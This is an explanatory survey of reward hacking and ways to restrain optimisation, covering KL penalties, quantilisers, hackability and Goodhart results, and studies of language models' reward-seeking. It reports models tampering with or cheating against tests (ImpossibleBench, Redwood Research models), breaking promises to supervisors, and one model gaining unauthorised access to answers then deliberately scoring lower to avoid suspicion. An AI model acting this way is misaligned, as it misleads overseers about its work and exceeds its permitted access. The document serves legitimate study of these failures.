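With *k* = 4, the agent optimises harder on difficult prompts and almost stops optimising on easy ones. This resembles satisficing, because the agent does little further optimisation on a prompt once it solves it reliably. But *k* can't be used to set the overall strength of optimisation, because raising it strengthens optimisation on some prompts and weakens it on others.

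Matrenok and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems and tested them on a 2026 competition that was newer than either model. Training with *k* = 2 or 4 usually led to a smaller improvement on single attempts but better results when the models had many attempts. The pattern was similar for programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed. It also appeared with a version of GRPO that had no KL penalty, a case the theory does not cover. KAPPO, which draws only one new answer per prompt, matched a specialised method that needs at least *k*. Measuring the original model's success rates beforehand added at most 5% to the training time.

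So *k* has a predictable qualitative effect, and a designer can calculate the ideal policy's response for each prompt. However, the experiments did not involve flawed rewards, and the method could make matters worse when rewards are flawed. The KL-penalised policy raises the probability of every successful answer by the same factor, whether it is honest or not. Suppose the model initially succeeds on a prompt 1% of the time, and half of those successes come from cheating the tests. Ordinary training then raises the cheating rate from 0.5% to about 3.5%, and *k* = 4 raises it to about 12%. Cheating is also most likely to make up a large share of the successes on difficult prompts.

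### What each method must measure

Proxy reward keeps rising as optimisation gets stronger, so it alone can't identify a good setting for any of these methods. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* gives this as the reason to choose β by accuracy on held-out questions rather than by training reward.

| Method | What the designer sets | What the designer must measure separately |
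|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised training | β or a KL budget | Quality of the trained model's answers at several settings |
| HedgeTune | *n*, λ or μ | True quality of a sample of answers, once, before use |
| Forecast from base samples | β | True quality of the same samples, since proxy scores forecast only proxy reward |
| Threshold reward | *B*, β and the sharpness of the threshold | Quality on a validation set, preferably with a different judge |
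| KAPPO | *k* and β | Whether the answers that count as successes are genuine |

Researchers often make these measurements with a second, larger model, whose errors need to differ from the proxy's. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version of this for *ensembles*, which average several reward models. As the number of models grows, their independent errors cancel but any shared error remains, and the trained policy converges on whatever that error favours. Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model are likely to share errors.

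Wahi describes a working system in which a language model flagged defects and an automatic judge checked its reasons. A change to the model's prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of flagged defects that were real, which the system measured separately, did not change. The model had started using words that the judge tended to pass.

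## Do agents that stop short of maximising still exploit flawed rewards?

An agent can increase its proxy reward by exploiting flaws in the proxy long before it gets near the maximum. In the ten-action example, moving one thousandth of the agent's probability from honest action 9 to the exploit raises expected proxy reward by 0.011 and lowers expected true reward by 0.019. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proved that such small changes exist for almost every imperfect proxy.

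### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* if some change of policy improves one and worsens the other. Formally, there must be two policies π and π′ with

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If a proxy and the true reward are unhackable, no increase in expected proxy return can lower expected true return, whatever route the agent takes.

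Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't randomise which rooms it cleans. If it can, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on both rewards, so the proxy ranks it above cleaning only the kitchen, which earns a proxy reward of 0 but a true reward of 1.

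The general result applies to an agent that can choose any policy, including random ones. For such an agent, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state. Each reward therefore has one direction in which it rises fastest, and unless the two directions coincide, moving in some other direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. An agent that gives every action some probability can always take an arbitrarily small step in that direction.

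Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem still holds when only high-scoring policies are considered, namely those within ε of the best proxy return, for any ε above zero. A satisficer accepts exactly this set when its threshold is ε below the maximum, so among the policies it accepts, a better proxy score can still mean a worse result. The theorem applies to any set of policies with "volume", so it also covers those within a fixed KL divergence of a base distribution that gives every action some probability.

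The theorem shows that a harmful improvement exists, but an agent may never find it. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless cases, in which some behaviour has a low proxy reward and a high true reward. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would undervalue solving climate change, but this doesn't matter because the robot won't do that while learning to wash dishes. They conclude that designers have to restrict the available policies or limit the optimisation, and they list quantilisers among the alternatives to plain reward maximisation. The theorem is therefore a reason to want restraint, but it doesn't show how much restraint would help.

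### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often stronger optimisation backfires. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They defined *optimisation pressure* as λ = e^(−α), where α sets how random the agent is. One version of the agent receives a bonus of α times the entropy of its choices. The other picks actions with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/α), where *Q* is the return from taking an action and then acting optimally. Both act almost at random when λ is near 0 and come close to maximising when λ is near 1.

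The experiments used small gridworlds, cliff-edge walks, tree-shaped problems and randomly generated environments. Each proxy blended the true reward with a second, randomly drawn reward, so some proxies were nearly right and others nearly useless. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. That share depends on how the proxies were made, so it doesn't predict how often this would happen in real tasks, but it does suggest that the pattern is common, though not universal.

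The explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never randomise. Each reward is a direction in this space. Training starts somewhere inside the solid and moves in the proxy reward's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the first part of this movement increases both rewards.

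Eventually the path hits a face and has to follow it in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. If this new direction is more than 90° from that of the true reward, true reward starts to fall. Each further face turns the path again, and each time proxy reward rises more slowly per unit of distance. A fall in true reward is therefore more likely late in training, and less likely when the two rewards point in similar directions.

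In the ten-action example, the angle between proxy and true reward is about 123°, so an agent that starts from a uniformly random policy loses true reward from the first step. An agent that starts from our base distribution avoids this only because it initially takes the exploit 1% of the time instead of 10%.

### Stopping in time

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Training should stop as soon as

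(gain in proxy return)/(distance moved) < sin θ × ‖*R*‖,

where ‖*R*‖ is the gain per unit of distance when the path runs straight along the proxy's direction. A step that passes this test makes an angle of at most 90° − θ with the proxy, so it makes an angle of at most 90° with any reward within θ of the proxy. It therefore can't lower the true reward. If θ is 30°, training stops once progress falls below half its fastest possible rate, and if θ is 60°, once it falls below 87%.

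Karwowski and colleagues proved that, if progress keeps slowing during training, this stopping point has the best worst case of any point on the path. In their experiments, the rule prevented the fall in true reward every time, but it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any reward compatible with θ would start to fall, even if most of the others would still be rising. The losses tended to be smaller when θ was small.

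This method depends on the designer's estimate of θ. If the estimate is too high, the agent only stops too soon, but if it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the agent may do as badly as one with no stopping rule. Estimating θ takes some access to the true reward, such as expert judgements of a sample of behaviour. A quantiliser needs the same kind of information if its *q* is set from the proxy's average error.

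A designer can train against many possible rewards at once instead of stopping early. Karwowski and colleagues derived a penalised objective for finding the policy with the best worst case among all policies, not just those on the training path. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly trains policies against a set of plausible proxies that remain sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

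### Rare, enormous errors

A KL limit restrains an agent on average, so it can fail if a few errors are large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether it fails depends on the *tail* of the proxy's scores, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the chance of a score above *t* shrinks at least exponentially as *t* grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

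An agent can raise its average proxy score by 10 by picking a very high score *t*, raising the chance of scoring above *t* to 10/*t*, and otherwise behaving as before. The table shows the KL divergence this requires, in nats (natural-log units), when the original chance of scoring above *t* was 1/*t*³ (a heavy tail) and when it was e^(−*t*).

| *t* | New chance of a score above *t* | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the exponential tail |
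|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the agent can get its 10 points with almost no KL divergence by relying on rarer, larger jackpots. Kwa and colleagues proved that this works for any heavy-tailed distribution and a gain of any size. If the jackpots are errors in the proxy, true reward hardly changes, because the agent behaves as before in all but a tiny fraction of cases. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. With a light tail, a limit on KL divergence also limits the gain, and a divergence near zero allows almost no gain.

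This is a problem for a satisficer that needs an average score some amount above the base level, say 10 points, and otherwise stays as close to the base distribution as it can. With heavy-tailed errors, the closest policy that meets the threshold is the one with the rarest and most extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues make this point about objectives that level off as the expected reward rises. Capping each score *before* averaging removes the incentive to seek extreme errors, for the same reason that an agent with capped utility rejected Armstrong's lottery ticket. But a cap can distort the task. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to care about very large gains or losses.

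Wahi notes that when every error falls within a range of width *M*, the KL divergence limits the change in average error from its base level to *M*√(KL/2). In the ten-action example *M* is 30, so a divergence of 0.0003 could change the average error by at most about 0.4. At larger divergences the limit is loose. The penalised agent with β = 5 had a divergence of 0.38, which allows a change of up to 13 points, but the actual change was about 4.

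Light-tailed errors are not enough to make optimisation safe either. Kwa and colleagues' proof that true reward then grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks also requires that errors be independent of true reward and that true reward have no upper bound. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and weaker conditions that sound sufficient are not. For instance, a proxy might be right on average at every level of quality but make large errors only on answers of ordinary quality. The highest scores would then go to ordinary answers that the proxy overrated.

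They also studied an agent that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold, which they suggest as a model of satisficing. If errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true reward of the accepted options returns to the base level as the threshold rises, because an extremely high score nearly always belongs to an ordinary option with a very large error. A quantiliser with a very small *q* chooses from the same options, so it would do only as well as imitation. It would avoid doing worse only because these errors are unrelated to quality, whereas an exploit like the one in our example is harmful.

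Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random sequences of text fragments with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for sequences that would fool the larger model. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse errors, but there is little sign so far that reward models of this kind have the heavy tails that catastrophic Goodhart requires. Over-optimisation of such models more likely happens because their errors are related to quality.

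### When the base distribution is a guess

A KL limit or a quantiliser also needs a safe base distribution. Designers usually want the agent to stay close to a trusted human, but they have a model trained to imitate that human. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that the difference between the human and the imitation can matter a great deal.

Suppose an imitator matches the human except that it gives a probability of 0.1% to an action the human would never take. The imitator is nearly perfect by the measure that imitation training minimises, since KL(human ‖ imitator) is only 0.001 nats. An agent that always takes the action has a divergence from the imitator of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which might be within its limit, but its divergence from the human is infinite. A quantiliser built on this imitator has the same weakness, since at *q* =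 0.001 it could take the action every time.

An imitator has good reason to leave some probability on behaviour it has never seen, because in a new situation it does not know enough to rule it out. Cohen and colleagues formalised this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human's behaviour and favours those with short programs. Any such explanation can be modified so that the person behaves exactly as before until some unprecedented event and then starts maximising the agent's reward. Until that event, the data fit both explanations equally well. If the modification adds Δ bits to the program, the imitator has to give the modified version at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

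The agent can therefore wait for the event and then switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy, incurring a one-time penalty of about Δ bits however long it goes on maximising. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues proved that their number falls extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

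No real system is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. The language model Mixtral played a student, and an agent that started as the same model played a teacher. A second model scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the agent received this score as its reward. They first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not tune it, because either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so large that the agent never learned anything. They then gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each conversation, which was 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

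With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and its empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added almost none. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and it preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent 82% of the time.

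Ten nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." The agent seems to have stayed within its allowed divergence from the imitator while moving much further from any real teacher. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't weaken the effect, and at 20 nats the agent was silent more often. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence of restraint, because a single change in behaviour can add little divergence and still determine everything that follows.

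Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every plausible explanation of the human's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If any plausible explanation gives an action zero probability, the agent can't take it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the human. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and it would also rule out useful actions that no human would think of.

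### Stronger agents and the same flawed reward

Researchers can also keep the reward fixed and vary the agent's capability, instead of changing a strength parameter. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this early on in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agent's network and, in some experiments, the length of training or the precision of its actions or observations. More capable agents got less true reward with five of the nine proxies.

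In four of those five, the change was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average journey time and the proxy was high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars onto the motorway with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the cars on the slip road permanently, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this. But greater capability was not always harmful. In Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks usually flew better and also scored more points in the real game.

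*Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) tests optimisation pressure in a more controlled way. The task is to design genetic circuits, sets of genes that switch one another on and off, by choosing components called gates from published libraries. A simulator that needs little compute predicts how clearly a circuit's on and off states differ. Reference models that need more compute use laboratory measurements of the individual gates to predict other properties, including how much the circuit slows the growth of its host cell.

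*Fidelity regret* is the reference score that a designer gives up by taking the cheap simulator's favourite design:

regret = best reference score − reference score of the cheap simulator's favourite.

Flynn divided this by the range of reference scores, so that 0 is the best possible design and 1 the worst. The main comparison had only 21,362 designs, so Flynn could score all of them and know in advance the regret from perfect maximisation. Regret averaged 0.37 over 72 combinations of library, circuit type and reference property. It was at least 0.5 in 25 of them and zero in only six.

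Falling short of the maximum proxy score did not reliably reduce regret. Flynn ran two search algorithms on the proxy simulator's score in 16 set-ups, with growth as the reference property. In seven of them, the average regret of the designs the algorithms returned was reliably at least as high as that of the design with the highest proxy score. In the worst set-up, it was more than three times as high. An agent that misses the highest proxy score may choose a design that scores slightly lower on the proxy but much lower on the reference.

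Flynn also had language models propose designs, without any training. When the models saw the proxy score and could revise their designs, regret rose from 0.60 after one round to 0.74 after five. With best-of-n, regret fell from 0.90 to 0.78 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and stayed at about 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5. This is weak evidence that best-of-n is safer, because its regret was already higher than that of the revised designs and had little room to rise.

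The most informative result comes from a matched control. For one type of circuit in a yeast library, Flynn used the low-compute simulator to select from a single set of proposals under increasing selection pressure, then scored the selections against two references.

| Reference | Regret of the cheap simulator's favourite | Regret at lowest pressure | Regret at highest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
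| Growth of the host cell | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Separation of on and off states | 0 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The same selections became worse by one standard and better by the other. So the effect of pressure depends on whether the option the proxy scores highest is also good by the standard that matters. The low-compute simulator leaves out growth altogether, and the gates it scores highest happen to burden the cell.

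Opus reached the exact maximum of the proxy score in 86% of runs, compared with 60% for Haiku, and its average regret was 0.05 higher. This agrees with Pan and colleagues, although the difference is small and barely statistically significant. The study also has no laboratory tests of whole circuits, so its references are better models, which may themselves be wrong.

Regret was lowest when Flynn spent part of the computing budget on better measurement. Setting aside 34% of it to re-score the low-compute simulator's top designs with the reference model gave an average regret of 0.016 above the unavoidable minimum, compared with 0.305 for the low-compute simulator alone and 0.034 for the reference model alone. Flynn chose the 34% figure using the same data, so it may not carry over to other problems. Rewards that penalised uncertainty about the low-compute simulator did much worse. Of 608 selections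 made with such rewards, 61 had lower regret than before, 137 had higher regret and the rest did not change.

### When less pressure helps

When a model optimises a simplified objective, experiments differ on what happens to true reward. Sometimes it keeps rising, and sometimes it never rises, so that even the mildest optimisation does harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the eventual fall in quality "a structural guarantee", but the experiments in which true reward keeps rising don't show one.

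Wahi gives a small exact example with five possible outputs. If the proxy overrates the two rarest outputs, which together make up 4% of the base distribution, true reward under best-of-n rises from 0.31 to 0.68 as n grows, then falls towards 0.10. If the proxy instead overrates the most common output, which makes up half of the base distribution, true reward falls from the start, so moderate pressure helps only in the first case.

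How rare an exploit must be depends on the design. In the ten-action example, we can raise the exploit's share of the base distribution, keep the nine honest actions equally likely, and find the share at which the smallest amount of optimisation no longer improves on imitation.

| Design | Largest exploit share at which slight pressure helps | If the exploit scores 200 |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, with β very high | 3% | 0.2% |
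| Best-of-2 | 9% | 9% |
| Quantiliser, with *q* just below 1 | 27% | 27% |

The quantiliser tolerates the most optimisation pressure because it first drops the worst honest action, whereas the penalised agent first favours whatever scores furthest above average, which is the exploit. Even for a quantiliser, slight pressure may bring only a slight gain. In Carey's experiments, most quantilisers beat the maximiser but did not clearly beat imitation.

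Some real exploits are so common that even an agent that optimises weakly can find them. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe research in which reward models had learned to prefer longer answers, and language models' answers grew steadily longer during training. Much of the apparent improvement came from length. Any model already produces some long answers, so it takes very little optimisation pressure to find this exploit. They also report that methods such as DPO can start to over-optimise before finishing one pass through the training data, which leaves little time for early stopping.

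An exploit can also be rare because it is hard to find, but more capable agents are more likely to find it, as happened in the traffic simulation. A setting that was safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for its successor.

Restraint works best when honest work can reach the score the designer asks for and only the exploit can reach extreme scores. Pan and colleagues found cases where this fails. When they let the cars in a traffic simulation control their acceleration more precisely, proxy reward stayed about the same but true reward fell. When they gave an agent managing an epidemic better information about infections, proxy reward was again similar and true reward fell slightly. A cap on proxy reward would not have prevented either change, because the agents did more harm at the same score.

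## Can the pursuit of reward be turned up or down in language models?

Developers already train language models with capped rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is used for many coding and mathematics tasks, a program checks the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Although no answer can score above 1, models trained this way still hack the reward by finding ways to pass the check without doing the task as intended.

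In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with automated tests. Both learned to tamper with the tests instead of doing the tasks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* similarly reports that models trained in four environments with loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

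Capping the reward removes the incentive to do better than a pass, but the model still has an incentive to pass. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that examines only the final result gives honest and fabricated solutions the same score. If the model can't find an honest solution, training can reward only a hack. Similarly, if a threshold is too high to reach honestly, only an exploit can meet it.

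### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models cheat when they can't pass in any other way. They took tasks from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained programming puzzles) and SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects), and changed the automated tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers to the same question. The researchers told the models to put the specification first, so a model's pass rate is its cheating rate.

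For SWE-bench, they kept only the tasks whose known correct fix failed the changed tests, which left 349 tasks in each version. The 103 LiveCodeBench puzzles had no standard solutions to check against. The table shows how much the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 depended on the conditions.

| Tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
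| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions and an option to stop | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |

All versions of the puzzle instructions forbade the model to change the tests. The strictest also told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The loosest told it to pass all the tests, which partly excuses the cheating. But GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time even without that instruction.

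Stricter wording reduced cheating, so instructions pass the direction test, but they are poorly calibrated. The wording that lowered GPT-5's cheating rate to 1% on the conflicting puzzles left o3's at 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, looser wording raised the rate by 12 percentage points for GPT-5 but only 5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, from 50% to 55%. A developer would have to measure the effect again for each model and type of task.

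The option to stop made a bigger difference on SWE-bench. A model that found an error in the task could submit a set phrase asking for human help, which ended the attempt. This cut o3's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Opus 4.1. The set phrase gave the models an alternative to cheating when no honest answer could pass, and it reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks relatively little. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on the solvable tasks.

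Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than on those of hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the cheating. They may have cheated less on the hard tasks because cheating also takes some understanding of the software. Stronger models generally cheated more, so capability explains part of the cheating, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

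### Effort, attempts and scores below the maximum

Many reasoning models have an effort setting, which controls how long they think before answering. It is probably the closest thing to a strength parameter that ordinary users can change. Zhong and colleagues ran all their reasoning models at medium effort or with a budget of 4,096 tokens, so their figures can't show whether a model cheats more when it thinks for longer.

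Letting the models submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. A developer who saw only the pass rate could not tell whether an increase came from honest success or cheating.

These models date from 2025, but the problem has continued. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software.

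They also cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who saw only the score might have mistaken the model for a satisficer. A score below the maximum is therefore weak evidence of restraint, since a model that expects scrutiny has a reason to avoid a perfect score.

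### Holding a quantity steady

Developers could also ask a model directly for a moderate result. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models can maintain moderate results in simple text simulations where the best behaviour is to avoid extremes. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each, with 100 steps per run. After every step, the model received the current quantities and a separate reward for each objective.

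In the simplest task, each model had to keep one quantity within 10 units of a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The model could add to the quantity but not reduce it, so it sometimes had to do nothing. Both models mostly succeeded.

Adding a second, independent quantity caused serious failures. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both quantities for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second one and finished 227 units above the target. In another run, it added larger and larger amounts, up to 325 units in a single step, and finished 10,978 units above the target.

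The models also had to divide ten units per step between two goals. Each goal brought diminishing returns, and unequal totals reduced the reward. Both models tended to neglect one of the goals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first goal from step 11 onwards, so the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. A hint to balance the goals helped, but the failures still occurred.

The reward formulas suggest that the models in these failures were driving up a quantity rather than pursuing reward, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to a runaway optimiser. The models were losing reward. In the last step of that run, Claude gained about 0.9 from ten more units for the first goal, while the penalty for imbalance was 460. When GPT-4o mini added 325 units, it gained 325 and lost about 110,000 for exceeding the target. A reward maximiser would have stopped adding units long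 before.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have continued the pattern of their own recent actions instead of responding to the results, or may have fallen back on a general assumption that more is better. They did not test these explanations, and they give no overall failure rates. The experiment does show that a model can understand a moderate target, meet it for dozens of steps and then drift away from it. Newer models may not behave the same way, but a short test would not reveal whether they do.

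### Whose preferences does the model follow?

Højmark and colleagues, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured something closer to the pursuit of reward itself. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader*, the process that scores its work, rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves identically to one that cares about the developers' intentions when the grader rewards what the developers want.

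A capable model that is told the grader wants one thing and the developers another may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the evaluators are looking for. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents described what the grader and another party preferred, but never showed an AI acting on those preferences.

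They trained two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that the company's leadership preferred single ones. For the other copy, they said the reverse. If *R*₁ is the rate at which the first copy uses double quotation marks and *R*₂ is the rate for the second, the measure is

gap = log(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − log(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)).

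A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The formula uses log-odds because a plain difference between percentages can't grow much when either rate is close to 0% or 100%.

The documents need to include the opposing preference. In early trials, they described only one party, and the models drew their own conclusions about what the others wanted. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style.

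To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership, then tested whether the method could tell them apart. It reliably identified the grader and leadership models. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests, which the researchers attribute to incomplete training and to the original model already leaning that way.

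### More training, more attention to the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four saved versions, or checkpoints, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that built capabilities without any safety training. They used three neutral features of coding style and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints had a stronger tendency to follow the grader's preferences over those of each other party. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

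They also tested the model on a choice with more at stake, in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
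| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate in the table, so the documents that said the grader rewards honesty caused most of the change. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

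This lets developers change what the model does, but not how strongly it pursues reward. The late checkpoint kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so its honesty depended on that belief. The measure also doesn't show how much reward a model aims for, since a model might always side with the grader and still aim only for a bare pass.

The two Redwood Research models that had learned to tamper with tests give further support. In one coding test, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, favoured the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to hack favoured it by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the average rose from 2 to 15 points. Rewarding hacks seems to have taught these models to favour the grader more broadly, since the invented documents never mentioned the hacks.

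The evidence for an increase over training comes from a single run of one family of models, measured mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents many times before the new beliefs reliably affected behaviour. They warn that if the method finds no effect in another model, it may be because the model isn't reward-seeking or because the documents didn't work.

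In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its RLVR training. The effect did not appear. This is a reason to doubt that such training always makes models more reward-seeking, but it doesn't undermine the result for o3.

### Why varied training might matter

If some training runs produce reward-seeking and others don't, developers need to know what makes the difference. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward in many environments,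 unlike a habit that suits only one.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose each training environment has its own useful habit, which starts out 100 times as likely as reward-seeking reasoning, and each round of training in an environment doubles the weight of every strategy that earns reward there. After twelve rounds in one environment, both weights have doubled twelve times, so the habit is still 100 times as likely. If the developer spreads the twelve rounds evenly over four environments, the weight of each habit doubles only three times, while the weight of reward-seeking reasoning doubles twelve times because it works in all four. Reward-seeking reasoning is then about five times as likely as the habit in each environment.

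*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with its own toy model. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning requires more varied training to become dominant if it is less likely at the start. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

If this is right, the variety of training tasks affects how strongly a model pursues reward, even though developers choose that variety for other reasons. Narrower training would weaken the pursuit, but it would also make it harder for the model to learn general skills. The example of the twelve rounds also depends on the assumptions that reward-seeking works everywhere and that no better-intentioned general strategy competes with it. A model that tries to do what its developers want could also succeed across many environments, if the graders reward that.

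Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that training could favour, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers may be able to help the intended motivations compete with these by using *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that a hack is acceptable. The model can then earn the reward without learning to defy its instructions.

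### Giving the model what it wants

If a model comes to want reward, developers could try to satisfy that desire. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such a preference to hunger, which can drive people to steal but causes little trouble when they have enough to eat. A developer loses almost nothing by giving the model a high score. Even if the model wants the score to update its weights, the developer can apply the update to a copy of the model and never deploy that copy.

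The developer first chooses a satiation fraction, such as 0.99. The model then chooses between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it ranks highest and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. The developer adjusts the payment until the model is indifferent between the two, and repeats this for different kinds of task. During normal use, the model receives the payment for every task unless the developer catches it undermining human control. It may also receive a small bonus for good work.

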